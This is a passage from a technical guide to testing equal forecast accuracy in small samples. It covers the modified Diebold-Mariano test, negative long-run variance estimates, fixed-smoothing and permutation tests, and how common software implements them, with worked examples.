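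The formula gives meaningless results when h is greater than n. Both n − h and n − h + 1 are then zero or negative, and their product can be positive. The Bank's five quarterly forecasts made three years ahead have n = 5 and h = 12, which gives a factor of 1.30 and would make the result look more significant.

The second change is to compare MDM with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal and allows for error in the estimated variance. At h = 1, the two changes together make the MDM test the ordinary t-test on the mean of the loss differentials, because the factor √[(n − 1)/n] replaces the divisor n in the variance with n − 1.

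That t-test is exact if the differentials are independent and normal. Differences between squared errors are seldom normal, and at h > 1 they are not independent, so for longer horizons the t distribution is a practical choice with no exact justification. The factor corrects only the average error in ω̂². An estimate from 24 observations can still be far too high or too low, and at longer horizons it can be negative.

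### The example with the correction

For the 24 one-step forecasts, MDM is 1.33 × 0.979 = 1.30. The 5% critical value with 23 degrees of freedom is 2.07, and the p-value rises from 0.18 to 0.21. At h = 3, MDM is 0.89 × 0.896 = 0.80, and the p-value rises from 0.37 to 0.43. At both horizons, the test fails to reject equal forecast accuracy at the 5% level, with or without the correction.

It matters more when the unmodified statistic is around 2 or 3. Dividing the t critical value by the factor gives the size that DM itself must reach before the modified test rejects at the 5% level:

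| n | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.53 | 3.45 | 7.72 | – |
| 12 | 2.30 | 2.78 | 4.08 | – |
| 24 | 2.11 | 2.31 | 2.68 | 3.98 |
| 48 | 2.03 | 2.12 | 2.27 | 2.65 |
| 80 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.14 | 2.32 |

A table that marks every uncorrected Diebold-Mariano statistic above 1.96 as significant therefore overstates significance slightly for 80 one-step forecasts and badly for a dozen forecasts made six months ahead.

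The correction is severe for the post-break samples counted earlier. With 13 twelve-month-ahead forecasts, the factor is 0.109, so DM would have to exceed 20 for the MDM test to reject equal accuracy. An analyst with so few forecasts at this horizon can compute the relative RMSE but can learn almost nothing from the MDM test.

The nine Bank forecasts are a milder case, with n = 9 and h = 4. Treating their loss differentials as independent gives a DM of 2.49 and a normal p-value of 0.013. Including the three autocovariances reduces DM to 1.53, with a p-value of 0.13. Multiplying by the small-sample factor of 0.609 reduces it to 0.93, with a p-value of 0.38 on 8 degrees of freedom. These nine overlapping forecasts therefore provide little evidence against equal accuracy, despite a relative RMSE of 0.66.

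Allowing for overlap increases the standard error here because the first three loss differentials are all large and positive, whereas it narrowed the earlier confidence interval for this ratio.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

A two-sided test rejects the null for large differences in either direction, which suits an analyst choosing between two methods with no prior commitment to either. A one-sided test rejects only when the challenger is sufficiently better, which suits a forecaster who will keep the benchmark unless the challenger beats it. With 23 degrees of freedom, the one-sided 5% critical value is 1.71 instead of 2.07, and the p-value in the one-step example is 0.10 instead of 0.21. The analyst must choose the direction before seeing which method has the lower RMSE, because choosing it afterwards doubles the true rate of false rejections.

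Readers need to know the order of subtraction to interpret the sign of the statistic. *Forecasting in the Fog*, for instance, reports a DM statistic of −1.671 (p = 0.097) for a comparison at six months. If the differential is the benchmark's loss minus the challenger's, as here, a negative value favours the benchmark. Many papers subtract in the opposite order.

Software packages handle one-sided tests differently. In R's dm.test function, the option "greater" sets the alternative hypothesis that the second method is more accurate (Athanasopoulos and Kuroptev, *Diebold-Mariano test for predictive accuracy*). An analyst who enters the benchmark's errors first and the challenger's second should therefore choose "greater" to test whether the challenger is more accurate. The econometrics package RATS prints a one-sided p-value for each method, and the two add to one. In the sample output in Estima's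 *DMARIANO Procedure*, they are 0.490 and 0.510, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.98.

### Other loss functions

The derivation does not require squared errors, so the analyst can use any measure of loss, such as the absolute error, and test whether the mean difference in loss is zero. Diebold and Mariano allow asymmetric losses, which suit a central bank that considers underpredicting inflation worse than overpredicting it. Diebold and Lopez argue that the right loss function is the one the user of the forecasts faces.

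The choice of loss function can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Athanasopoulos and Kuroptev's documentation for dm.test compares exponential smoothing with an ARIMA model on the last 20 observations of a series on internet use. The ARIMA model's RMSE is 2% higher, but its mean absolute error is 5% lower. With squared errors, the test statistic is −0.14 and the p-value is 0.89, so the difference in RMSE is not statistically significant. A test with squared errors corresponds to the relative RMSE, and a test with absolute errors corresponds to the ratio of mean absolute errors. A table that prints one kind of ratio beside the other kind of p-value is easy to misread.

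*Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) describes how the same formula can also test forecast encompassing, the hypothesis that combining a first forecast with a second would not reduce the first one's MSE. If e₁ and e₂ are their errors, the analyst sets d_t = e₁(e₁ − e₂) and computes MDM as before. The test is one-sided because a positive mean of d_t implies that the second forecast should get some weight in the combination. This test can be useful after a break, when a challenger that is no more accurate than the benchmark may still contain information the benchmark lacks.

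### What common software does

Programs that report a "Diebold-Mariano test" differ in how many autocovariances they include, how they weight them, whether they apply the 1997 small-sample correction, and which reference distribution they use.

R's dm.test applies the correction and the t distribution automatically. It uses h − 1 autocovariances with equal weights, but h defaults to 1, so a user who forgets to set it for three-month-ahead forecasts gets a test that ignores the overlap. If the estimated long-run variance is negative, the function prints a warning and repeats the calculation with h = 1, so the resulting p-value also ignores the overlap. An alternative setting uses Bartlett weights, which multiply the autocovariance at lag k by 1 − k/h and prevent a negative estimate.

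In Python, statsmodels leaves the correction off by default and uses the normal distribution. It also uses Bartlett weights, with the number of lags equal to h − 1 or the cube root of n rounded up, whichever is larger. For 24 forecasts that means three lags even at h = 1. RATS also leaves the correction off, and gives the autocovariances equal weights. EViews' *Forecast Evaluation* applies the correction and the t distribution, but computes only the one-step version of the test, so its output for longer horizons doesn't account for the overlap between forecasts. Aptech's *dmTest* for GAUSS defaults to h = 1 and labels it "no correction", although the 1997 factor is slightly below 1 even at that horizon.

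For the 24 three-month-ahead forecasts in the example, these settings give the following results, if the autocovariance at lag three is zero:

| Settings | ω̂² | Statistic | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lags, equal weights, 1997 correction | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Two lags, equal weights, no correction | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Two lags, Bartlett weights, 1997 correction | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
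| Three lags, Bartlett weights, no correction | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| No lags, 1997 correction | 0.49 | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| No lags, no correction | 0.49 | 1.33 | 0.18 |

The first row is dm.test with h set to 3, the fourth is the statsmodels default for h = 3, and the fifth is what dm.test returns if the user leaves h at 1. None of the p-values is near 5%, but the largest is more than twice the smallest. With a stronger challenger, a spread that wide could change whether the test rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level.

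Baum's Stata module, *DMARIANO*, raises a different problem with its default number of lags. The copy of its code in Stata's mailing-list archive (Stata, 2011) uses squared errors and equal weights by default. *Diebold Mariano Test with the dmariano package*, a user-forum question by Zielinski, reports that the help file sets the default number of lags at 12 × (n/100)^¼, whatever the horizon. Zielinski had between 15 and 50 forecasts, for which the rule gives 7 to 10 lags, and found that the test decision was very sensitive to this choice.

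For 24 independent loss differentials, the rule gives eight lags, as if h were 9, and the bias formula shows that the estimated variance is then on average 58% too low. A user with one-step forecasts should set the number of lags to zero, as the h − 1 rule implies, then multiply the statistic by √[(n − 1)/n] and use the t distribution. Regressing d_t on a constant gives the same result in any program, because the ordinary t-statistic on the constant is the MDM statistic at h = 1.

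## Longer horizons and the estimate of the long-run variance

At longer horizons, the DM and MDM statistics are only as reliable as ω̂², the estimate of the long-run variance. With a few dozen loss differentials, this estimate is imprecise and sometimes negative. When it is negative, the statistics are undefined because they require its square root. Newer tests use variance estimates that cannot be negative and larger critical values that account for the imprecision of small-sample estimates.

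### Why a variance estimate can be negative

The usual estimate of the long-run variance can be negative, even though the true variance cannot. It adds up several autocovariances with equal weights, and each has its own sampling error. At h = 2 it is γ̂₀ + 2γ̂₁, which is negative whenever the sample autocorrelation at lag one is below −0.5. If the true autocorrelations are zero beyond lag one, the true lag-one autocorrelation cannot be below −0.5, but its estimate from eight observations can be by chance.

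The problem gets worse as h approaches n, where the estimate is exactly zero for any data. With eight forecasts and h = 6, the estimate includes lags 0 to 5 and leaves out lags 6 and 7. Adding those two lags would bring it to zero, so it must equal minus twice their sum:

ω̂² = −2(γ̂₆ + γ̂₇) = −¼ [(d₁ − d̄)(d₇ − d̄) + (d₂ − d̄)(d₈ − d̄) + (d₁ − d̄)(d₈ − d̄)].

Apart from the mean, the formula uses only the first two and last two loss differentials. If all four are on the same side of the mean, the variance estimate is negative. Whether this happens is a matter of luck and has little to do with how precisely d̄ measures the difference in accuracy.

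Diebold and Mariano expected negative estimates to be rare, but the early simulations behind that view went only two steps ahead. In 2017 Harvey and colleagues simulated longer horizons. They drew normal forecast errors for two equally accurate methods, with 8 to 64 forecasts and horizons of two to six periods, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. In the simplest version the errors have no serial correlation, but the analyst does not know this and includes h − 1 autocovariances anyway. The estimate was negative in this percentage of samples:

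| Horizon | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 2 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| h = 3 | 17.5 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| h = 4 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| h = 5 | 35.2 | 17.5 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| h = 6 | 42.2 | 21.7 | 8.5 | 1.7 |

Positive serial correlation makes negative estimates less common because it raises the autocovariances. With strongly correlated errors, the last row falls to 36.7%, 12.1%, 2.4% and 0.1%. The two methods' relative accuracy makes almost no difference to the frequency of negative estimates.

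These sample sizes are realistic. Harvey and colleagues mention published studies in which the variance estimate was negative with 18 and 24 forecasts at horizons of five or six periods. They also ran simulations matched to a real exercise that used autoregressions to forecast euro-area inflation. Negative estimates were very rare at one year ahead, with 29 quarterly forecasts. They occurred in about 15% of samples at two years ahead, with 25 forecasts, and in about a third at three years ahead, with 21 forecasts.

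### What to do with a negative estimate

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test automatically rejects equal accuracy. A cautious analyst could instead never reject in such cases. One could also recompute the statistic with h = 1, as R's dm.test does, or use Bartlett weights, either in every sample or only when the usual estimate is negative.

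Harvey and colleagues compared these rules with a test that uses a different variance estimate, the weighted periodogram, explained below. For 16 six-step forecasts and a nominal size of 10%, the two-sided tests rejected a true null this often:

| Method | Uncorrelated errors | Strongly correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| MDM, negative estimate counts as a rejection | 0.340 | 0.277 |
| MDM, negative estimate counts as a non-rejection | 0.123 | 0.156 |
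| MDM, recomputed with h = 1 if negative | 0.145 | 0.208 |
| MDM, Bartlett weights if negative | 0.196 | 0.218 |
| Bartlett weights in every sample | 0.227 | 0.312 |
| Weighted periodogram | 0.092 | 0.118 |

Automatic rejection is the worst rule when the errors are uncorrelated, because it counts every failure of the formula as a significant difference. Recomputing with h = 1 works tolerably when there is no serial correlation, but it doubles the rate of false rejections when there is a lot. Declining to reject is the best of the MDM rules, although its size is still above 10% and it reduces power. After adjusting the critical values to give every test the correct size, Harvey and colleagues found that MDM with this rule detected a large difference in accuracy in 44% of the samples with uncorrelated errors, against 63% for the weighted periodogram.

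For one-step forecasts, the estimate of the long-run variance cannot be negative. With 16 such forecasts, MDM had a size of 0.091 and a power of 0.82, compared with 0.087 and 0.66 for the weighted periodogram. Harvey and colleagues therefore recommend MDM at h = 1 and the weighted periodogram at longer horizons.

### Four tests with wider critical values

The weighted periodogram test is one of several "fixed-smoothing" tests. They all use the DM test's numerator, √n × d̄, but they estimate the long-run variance in other ways and use critical values that allow for the error in that estimate. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) studies two of them, and the R package ForeComp by Shin and Schor includes all four described here.

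The nine Bank of England forecasts have loss differentials of 22.6, 42.7, 37.3, 14.1, 3.9, 2.2, −1.8, −0.6 and −0.2 against the benchmark that always predicts 2%. Their mean is 13.4, and √9 times the unrounded mean is about 40.1, so each statistic is 40.1 divided by the square root of a variance estimate. Because these differentials are so unstable, the results only illustrate the methods.

The fixed-b test uses Bartlett weights with a bandwidth M:

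ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2 Σ (1 − k/M) γ̂_k, summing over k = 1 to M − 1.

It takes its name from the ratio b = M/n, which determines the critical value. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the critical value is approximately

1.9600 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³.

At b = 0 the critical value is the normal value of 1.96. Coroneo and Iacone recommend setting M to √n rounded down, which is 3 for the nine forecasts. With M = 3, the variance estimate is 545, the statistic is 1.72, and the critical value at b = 1/3 is 2.98.

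The weighted periodogram test measures how much of the variation in d_t comes from slow cycles. Slow movements matter most for the precision of a mean, since fast ones largely cancel within the sample. For a cycle that completes j full turns over the sample, the analyst computes

P_j = [(Σ d_t cos(2πjt/n))² + (Σ d_t sin(2πjt/n))²] / n

and averages the first m of these terms:

ω̂² = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_m) / m.

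The estimate is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. Each of the m cycles contributes a cosine term and a sine term, so the test uses Student's t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Coroneo and Iacone recommend setting m to the cube root of n, rounded down. For nine forecasts m = 2, with P₁ = 973 and P₂ = 185. Their average is 579, so the statistic is 1.67. The 5% critical value with four degrees of freedom is 2.78, and the p-value is 0.17.

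The equal-weighted cosine test follows the same idea with a different set of waves. It computes

Λ_j = √(2/n) Σ d_t cos[πj(t − ½)/n]

for j = 1 to B, averages the squares of these B terms to estimate the long-run variance, and uses a t distribution with B degrees of freedom. The default for B in ForeComp is 0.4 × n^⅔, rounded down. For nine forecasts that is 1, and the critical value with one degree of freedom is 12.7, so the test can hardly ever reject. The cosine estimator belongs to a wider family, the orthonormal-series estimators. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) uses that family to compare forecasts across groups of series.

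The Ibragimov-Müller test needs no formula for the long-run variance. The analyst cuts the sample into q consecutive blocks, averages d_t within each, and runs an ordinary t-test on the q averages with q − 1 degrees of freedom. Neighbouring observations may be correlated, but the averages of long enough blocks should be nearly independent. Three blocks of three Bank forecasts give averages of 34.2, 6.7 and −0.8, and the t-statistic is 1.26, against a critical value of 4.30 with two degrees of freedom.

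The 5% critical values for the recommended or default bandwidths show how much these tests demand of a small sample:

| n | MDM | Fixed-b, M = √n | Weighted periodogram, m = n^⅓ | Cosine, B = 0.4 n^⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.36 | 2.72 | 2.78 | 12.71 |
| 12 | 2.20 | 2.72 | 2.78 | 4.30 |
| 24 | 2.07 | 2.46 | 2.78 | 3.18 |
| 48 | 2.01 | 2.34 | 2.45 | 2.57 |
| 80 | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.31 | 2.36 |

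With 24 forecasts, m is 2, so the critical value for the weighted periodogram statistic is 2.78, from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The columns are not directly comparable at longer horizons, because the MDM statistic is also multiplied by the 1997 correction factor, which shrinks it.

All four tests require a choice of M, m, B or q. Chen and Lai (2026), in *Self-normalized tests for multistep conditional predictive ability*, propose a test without one. They add up the deviations d_t − d̄ from the start of the sample to each date and divide these running totals by √n. R is the gap between the highest and lowest results, and the test statistic is n × d̄² / R². The unknown long-run variance scales the numerator and denominator equally, so it cancels in large samples. In their simulations, the test corrects much of the over-rejection of conventional methods. The test needs its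 own table of critical values, and its theory assumes estimation windows of limited length, which excludes expanding windows.

### Why an inconsistent estimate gives a better test

The usual theory lets M grow with n, but more slowly, so that M/n shrinks to zero. The estimate ω̂² is then consistent, meaning that it converges to the true long-run variance as the sample grows, and the statistic is normal in the limit. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2022), in *Density forecast comparison in small samples*, point out that M/n is never zero in a real sample and may be far from negligible in a small one. With 24 forecasts and M = 4, it is one sixth.

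Fixed-smoothing theory instead holds M/n or m constant as n grows. The variance estimate is then inconsistent because it remains random however long the sample. The estimate is computed as before, but the reference distribution is now that of a normal variable divided by the square root of a noisy variance estimate, which has fatter tails than the normal. The test has better size because its critical values account for the noise in the variance estimate.

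Simulations isolate this effect by applying two sets of critical values to the same statistics. In the online appendix to the 2020 paper, Coroneo and Iacone simulate 40 forecasts whose errors overlap as six-step errors do. The standard DM test rejects a true null 17.3% of the time at a nominal 5%. The alternatives have these sizes:

| Variance estimate | Normal critical values | Fixed-smoothing critical values |
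|---|---|---|
| Bartlett, M = 3 | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| Bartlett, M = 6 | 0.133 | 0.064 |
| Weighted periodogram, m = 3 | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Weighted periodogram, m = 6 | 0.112 | 0.074 |

Larger critical values help in every row, but they correct only for the noise in the estimate, not its bias. The Bartlett estimate with M = 3 includes only two autocovariances, although the errors are correlated up to lag five, so it is too low on average and the size stays at 0.105. With m = 6, the periodogram average includes faster cycles that are weaker than the slow ones, so it is also too low.

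Fixed-smoothing tests therefore work best with a large M or a small m, which reduces the bias, while the critical values account for the extra noise. Coroneo and colleagues note that the theory even permits M = n or m = 1. These choices reduce power because they require larger critical values. With m = 1, the critical value is 4.30 whatever the sample size.

Bootstrap critical values had good size in the same simulations. With M = 6, for example, the size was 0.039, compared with 0.064 for fixed-b critical values. Coroneo and Iacone prefer fixed-smoothing asymptotics because it comes slightly closer to the achievable power at n = 40 and needs far less computation.

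Shin and Schor ran a different set of simulations, in which one method always forecasts zero and the other uses a rolling mean. They made the two equally accurate and drew 5,000 samples for each setting. For 75 forecasts and a nominal size of 5%, the average rejection rates were:

| Test | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM | 0.047 | 0.061 | 0.160 |
| MDM | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.108 |
| Bartlett with a large M, normal critical values | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.118 |
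| Fixed-b, same M | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| Cosine | 0.052 | 0.041 | 0.045 |

The MDM test has accurate size at one and three steps, but at twelve steps it rejects a true null about twice as often as it should. The loss differential in these samples stays correlated beyond lag h − 1, but the MDM test also rejected 10.3% of the time at h = 12 when Shin and Schor simulated data in which the correlation stops at that lag, as the DM formula assumes. Even the correct eleven autocovariances are too noisy when they are estimated from 75 observations. The fixed-b test rejected 4.8% of the time.

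The third and fourth rows use the same statistic with different critical values. An analyst who chooses a large bandwidth but keeps 1.96 as the critical value over-rejects at every horizon.

### Forty nowcasts of output growth

A comparison by Shin and Schor shows how much the choice of test can matter. They compare the Survey of Professional Forecasters' median nowcast of US output growth, meaning its forecast for the current quarter, with a no-change benchmark. The sample has 40 forecasts from 2007 to 2016 and includes the financial crisis. Nowcasts don't overlap, so Shin and Schor set h = 1. The critical values and p-values below follow from the statistics and bandwidths they report.

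| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM | 2.79 | 1.96 | 0.005 |
| MDM | 2.76 | 2.02 | 0.009 |
| Bartlett, M = 4, normal critical value | 2.24 | 1.96 | 0.025 |
| Fixed-b, M = 9 | 2.26 | 2.64 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Weighted periodogram, m = 3 | 1.98 | 2.45 | 0.095 |
| Cosine, B = 4 | 1.83 | 2.78 | 0.14 |
| Ibragimov-Müller, five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | 0.098 |

The DM test, the MDM test and the Bartlett test with normal critical values all reject equal accuracy at the 5% level, but none of the fixed-smoothing tests does. Shin and Schor suspect that the standard tests reject because of size distortion and recommend relying on the fixed-smoothing results. Three of the four fixed-smoothing tests still reject at the 10% level, so the evidence that the survey is more accurate than a no-change forecast is moderate rather than strong.

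The bandwidth explains most of the disagreement. With Bartlett weights, the statistic and the fixed-b critical value change as follows:

| M | Statistic | Fixed-b 5% critical value | Reject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.79 | 2.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.24 | 2.26 | No |
| 6 | 2.19 | 2.41 | No |
| 9 | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |

At M = 1 the estimate is just the variance, as in the DM test. At M = 4 the added autocovariances increase the estimate by about half and reduce the statistic to 2.24, which exceeds the normal critical value of 1.96 but falls just short of the fixed-b value of 2.26. At larger M the statistic barely changes while the fixed-b critical value keeps rising. Shin and Schor find that the test rejects only at M = 1, 2 and 3, so an analyst would have to choose an unusually small bandwidth to find a significant difference.

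ForeComp plots such results. For each bandwidth M, it shows whether the test rejects and gives estimates of the size distortion and power loss. The size estimate comes from simulating a time-series model fitted to the loss differentials, and 40 observations are too few to estimate such a model well. The pattern of rejections is more reliable because it needs no model. For four-quarter-ahead unemployment forecasts, the survey beats the no-change forecast at every bandwidth in 1987–1996 but only at M = 1 in 1997–2006, so readers can trust the earlier result much more.

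### A naive benchmark can cause autocorrelation at one step

The h − 1 rule assumes optimal forecasts, and a random walk is seldom optimal. Coroneo and Iacone examine the survey's unemployment nowcasts for 2007–2016, again with 40 observations. The random walk's errors have an autocorrelation of 0.70 at lag one, because unemployment rises for several quarters in a recession and a no-change forecast misses in the same direction each time. The survey's errors have an autocorrelation of 0.26. Much of the random walk's persistence carries over to the loss differential, which has autocorrelations of 0.67 at lag one and 0.30 at lag two.

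The standard DM statistic is 2.83, a clear rejection. With Bartlett weights and M = 6 it is 1.81, which is not significant even at the 10% level under the fixed-b test. The no-change benchmark is popular because it is simple, but here that simplicity makes the standard DM test unreliable.

Fixed-smoothing tests handle moderate autocorrelation and fail when it is strong. In their paper on strong dependence, Coroneo and Iacone simulate 50 forecasts from two equally accurate methods, one of which ignores a persistent predictor. The more persistent the predictor, the more autocorrelated the loss differential. These are the sizes at a nominal 5%:

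| Autocorrelation of the predictor | Fixed-b, M = 7 | Weighted periodogram, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.052 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| 0.75 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.191 |
| 0.95 | 0.380 | 0.324 |

Fifty observations of a very persistent series contain only a few independent swings, so no estimate of the long-run variance can be accurate. An inaccurate estimate can also make a test miss a real difference. Coroneo and Iacone compare one-quarter-ahead forecasts of euro-area inflation from an autoregression with a rolling ten-year average, over 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. The autoregression's MSE is 0.135 and the benchmark's is 0.970, a relative RMSE of 0.37. The loss differential has an autocorrelation of 0.85, and the weighted periodogram statistic with m = 3 is 2.09, below the critical value of 2.45. The fixed-b test with M = 6 narrowly rejects, with a statistic of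 2.43 against a critical value of 2.37.

It seems surprising that a 63% reduction in RMSE is only borderline significant. Coroneo and Iacone warn that showing that a forecast beats a poor benchmark can be harder than showing that it beats a good one, because the poor benchmark makes persistent errors. They therefore endorse Diebold's advice to check the loss differential before relying on the test.

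### Choosing between MDM and fixed-smoothing

Harvey and colleagues advise using MDM for one-step forecasts and the weighted periodogram for longer horizons. Shin and Schor advise favouring the fixed-smoothing result whenever the tests disagree, which amounts to using fixed-smoothing at every horizon. Both rules therefore lead to fixed-smoothing for h above 1, where the simulations strongly favour it. They differ only for one-step forecasts, and they give opposite answers for the 40 nowcasts.

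Harvey and colleagues' case for MDM at one step comes from simulations in which one-step loss differentials have no autocorrelation. Under that condition MDM has the correct size and more power, which is valuable when n is small. At n = 16, power was 0.82 against 0.66. But loss differentials are often autocorrelated when the benchmark is naive. If d_t follows a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.3, its long-run variance is 1.86 times its ordinary variance, and a nominal 5% test that leaves out the autocovariances rejects a true null about 15% of the time in large samples. With a coefficient of 0.2, the rate is about 11%.

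Testing for autocorrelation first is unreliable with 24 forecasts, because a sample autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.2 and a true value of 0.3 would often go undetected. The benchmark is a better guide to which test to use. MDM is a sensible choice at one step when both methods are competent models that the forecaster re-estimates regularly, because their errors should not persist for long. When the benchmark is a random walk or a fixed number, fixed-smoothing is safer, which justifies its lower power.

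At longer horizons, the bandwidth still has to be chosen. Harvey and colleagues find that the weighted periodogram with m = n^⅓ works well except with eight forecasts and long horizons. With n = 8, h = 6 and strongly correlated errors, a nominal 10% test with m = 2 rejected a true null 24% of the time. With m = 1 the rate was 9.8%, but that test rejects at the 5% level only when the statistic exceeds 4.30.

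No choice of bandwidth makes the test reliable in the most extreme post-break samples. The hardest cases Harvey and colleagues simulated were eight forecasts made six steps ahead and 21 made twelve steps ahead. A sample of 13 monthly forecasts made twelve months ahead contains even less independent information for its horizon. Its loss differential would behave much like the persistent series for which the fixed-smoothing tests over-reject, so there is little reason to trust a p-value computed with the weighted periodogram.

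An analyst who tries all four tests with several bandwidths can usually find the answer they want, so the test and bandwidth should be chosen before seeing the results. The alternative is to show several versions. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) reports the original DM test, the version with the 1997 correction, the cosine test and a plain t-test side by side, so that readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the method.

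## Sign, rank and permutation tests

The DM test and its variants divide d̄ by an estimate of its standard error, and with a dozen forecasts that estimate is poor. Sign, rank and permutation tests don't use this estimate, so they avoid the negative variances that Harvey and colleagues found. They instead calculate how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. For one-step forecasts this calculation can be exact even with n = 8. But the tests have different null hypotheses, and some have little bearing on the relative RMSE.

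### Counting the periods won

The sign test uses only the number of periods in which the challenger's forecast was closer to the outturn. If each method is equally likely to win a period and the periods are independent, the number of wins follows the same binomial distribution as heads in n tosses of a fair coin. DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, list the critical counts for up to 60 forecasts. The two-sided test at the 5% level needs this many wins for one method:

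| n | Wins needed | Actual rate of false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 10 | 3.9% |
| 24 | 18 | 2.3% |
| 48 | 32 | 2.9% |
| 80 | 50 | 3.3% |

A sign test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis less than 5% of the time because the number of wins must be a whole number. With 24 forecasts, 17 wins give a two-sided p-value of 0.064 and 18 give 0.023.

The sign test counts the periods in which each forecast was closer to the outturn, so squared and absolute errors always give the same result. An analyst can therefore use it even when the size of some errors is in doubt, for instance because the outturns may still be revised, as long as it is clear which forecast was closer in each period.

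### Winning often and missing badly

A method can win most periods and still have the higher RMSE. Suppose a challenger wins ten periods out of twelve. In those ten, its squared error is lower by 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1.0. In the two periods it loses, its squared error is higher by 3 and 4. The gains add up to 5.5 and the losses to 7, so d̄ is −0.125. If the benchmark's MSE is 2, the challenger's is 2.125 and the relative RMSE is 1.03.

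The sign test rejects in the challenger's favour, with a p-value of 0.039. The benchmark can still have the lower RMSE because the test concerns the median of d_t, which is 0.45, while the RMSE reflects the mean. The challenger suits a user who wants to be closer most of the time, but the benchmark is better for one whose loss rises with the square of the error.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the sizes of d_t only through their ranks. The analyst ranks the absolute values of d_t from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest, then adds up the ranks of the periods the challenger won. In the example, the challenger won the periods ranked 1 to 10, so the sum is 55 out of a possible 78 and the p-value is 0.23. The two periods it lost have ranks 11 and 12, and would have the same ranks if their absolute values were 30 and 40.

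Diebold and Lopez note that the signed-rank test can be more powerful than the sign test, but requires d_t to have a symmetric distribution. If the distribution is symmetric, its mean equals its median, so the signed-rank test also tests for equal MSE. Ten small gains and two large losses do not look symmetric, although twelve observations are too few to be sure.

### Swapping the labels

A permutation test can use d̄ itself, but it relies on exchangeability. *Exact Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy* (Luger, 2004), a Bank of Canada working paper, takes this as its null hypothesis. Two methods' errors are exchangeable if swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For example, errors of 2 for the benchmark and 1 for the challenger are as likely as the reverse. Swapping the labels in one period changes only the sign of d_t, so given the sizes of the n loss differentials, all 2ⁿ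 patterns of signs are equally likely. The p-value is the share of patterns in which |d̄| is at least as large as the observed value.

Döhrn (2019), in *Comparing Forecast Accuracy in Small Samples*, illustrates the permutation test with five years of forecasts. One forecaster's absolute error is smaller by 0.4, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 in four of the years and larger by 0.3 in the other, for an average advantage of 0.32. Of the 32 possible combinations of signs for these differences, only three give an average of at least 0.32: the original, the one with the 0.3 reversed (0.44), and the one with both the 0.3 and the 0.2 reversed (0.36). The one-sided p-value is therefore 3/32, or 9.4%. Even a forecaster with the smaller error in all five years would have a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 6.3%, so a two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six forecasts.

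In the twelve-period example, 3,152 of the 4,096 patterns have a |d̄| of at least 0.125. The p-value is therefore 0.77, close to the MDM test's 0.79:

| Test | Weight of each period | Favours | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | Challenger | 0.039 |
| Signed-rank | Rank of \|d_t\| | Challenger | 0.23 |
| Permutation of d̄ | \|d_t\| | Benchmark | 0.77 |
| MDM | \|d_t\| | Benchmark | 0.79 |

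Luger shows that the first three tests belong to one family. They flip the same signs and differ only in their weights. None requires normal errors or constant variance, so a period of high volatility after a break does not invalidate them.

A computer can list all 16.8 million patterns for 24 forecasts. For much longer samples, the analyst draws patterns at random. Luger counts the observed pattern as one of the draws, which keeps the rate of false rejections at the intended level no matter how few draws there are.

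### How the tests perform

Luger simulated normal errors from two equally accurate methods, 5,000 times for each setting. At a nominal 5%, the tests rejected this percentage of the time when the two methods' errors were uncorrelated with each other:

| Horizon | Test | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | DM | 10.1 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| h = 1 | MDM | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
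| h = 1 | Permutation | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| h = 2 | DM | 21.5 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| h = 2 | MDM | 11.5 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| h = 2 | Permutation, split sample | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

With eight one-step-ahead forecasts, the MDM test rejects slightly less often than it should, so the permutation test offers little improvement. With eight two-step-ahead forecasts, MDM rejects more than twice as often as it should, while the permutation test still has the correct size.

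This accuracy does not reduce power at one step. When one method had half the other's MSE, a relative RMSE of 0.71, the permutation test detected the difference in 42% of samples of 32 forecasts, against 41% for a DM test with corrected critical values. At two steps, the permutation test detected it in 25% of samples and the DM test in 31%, because the permutation test must split the sample.

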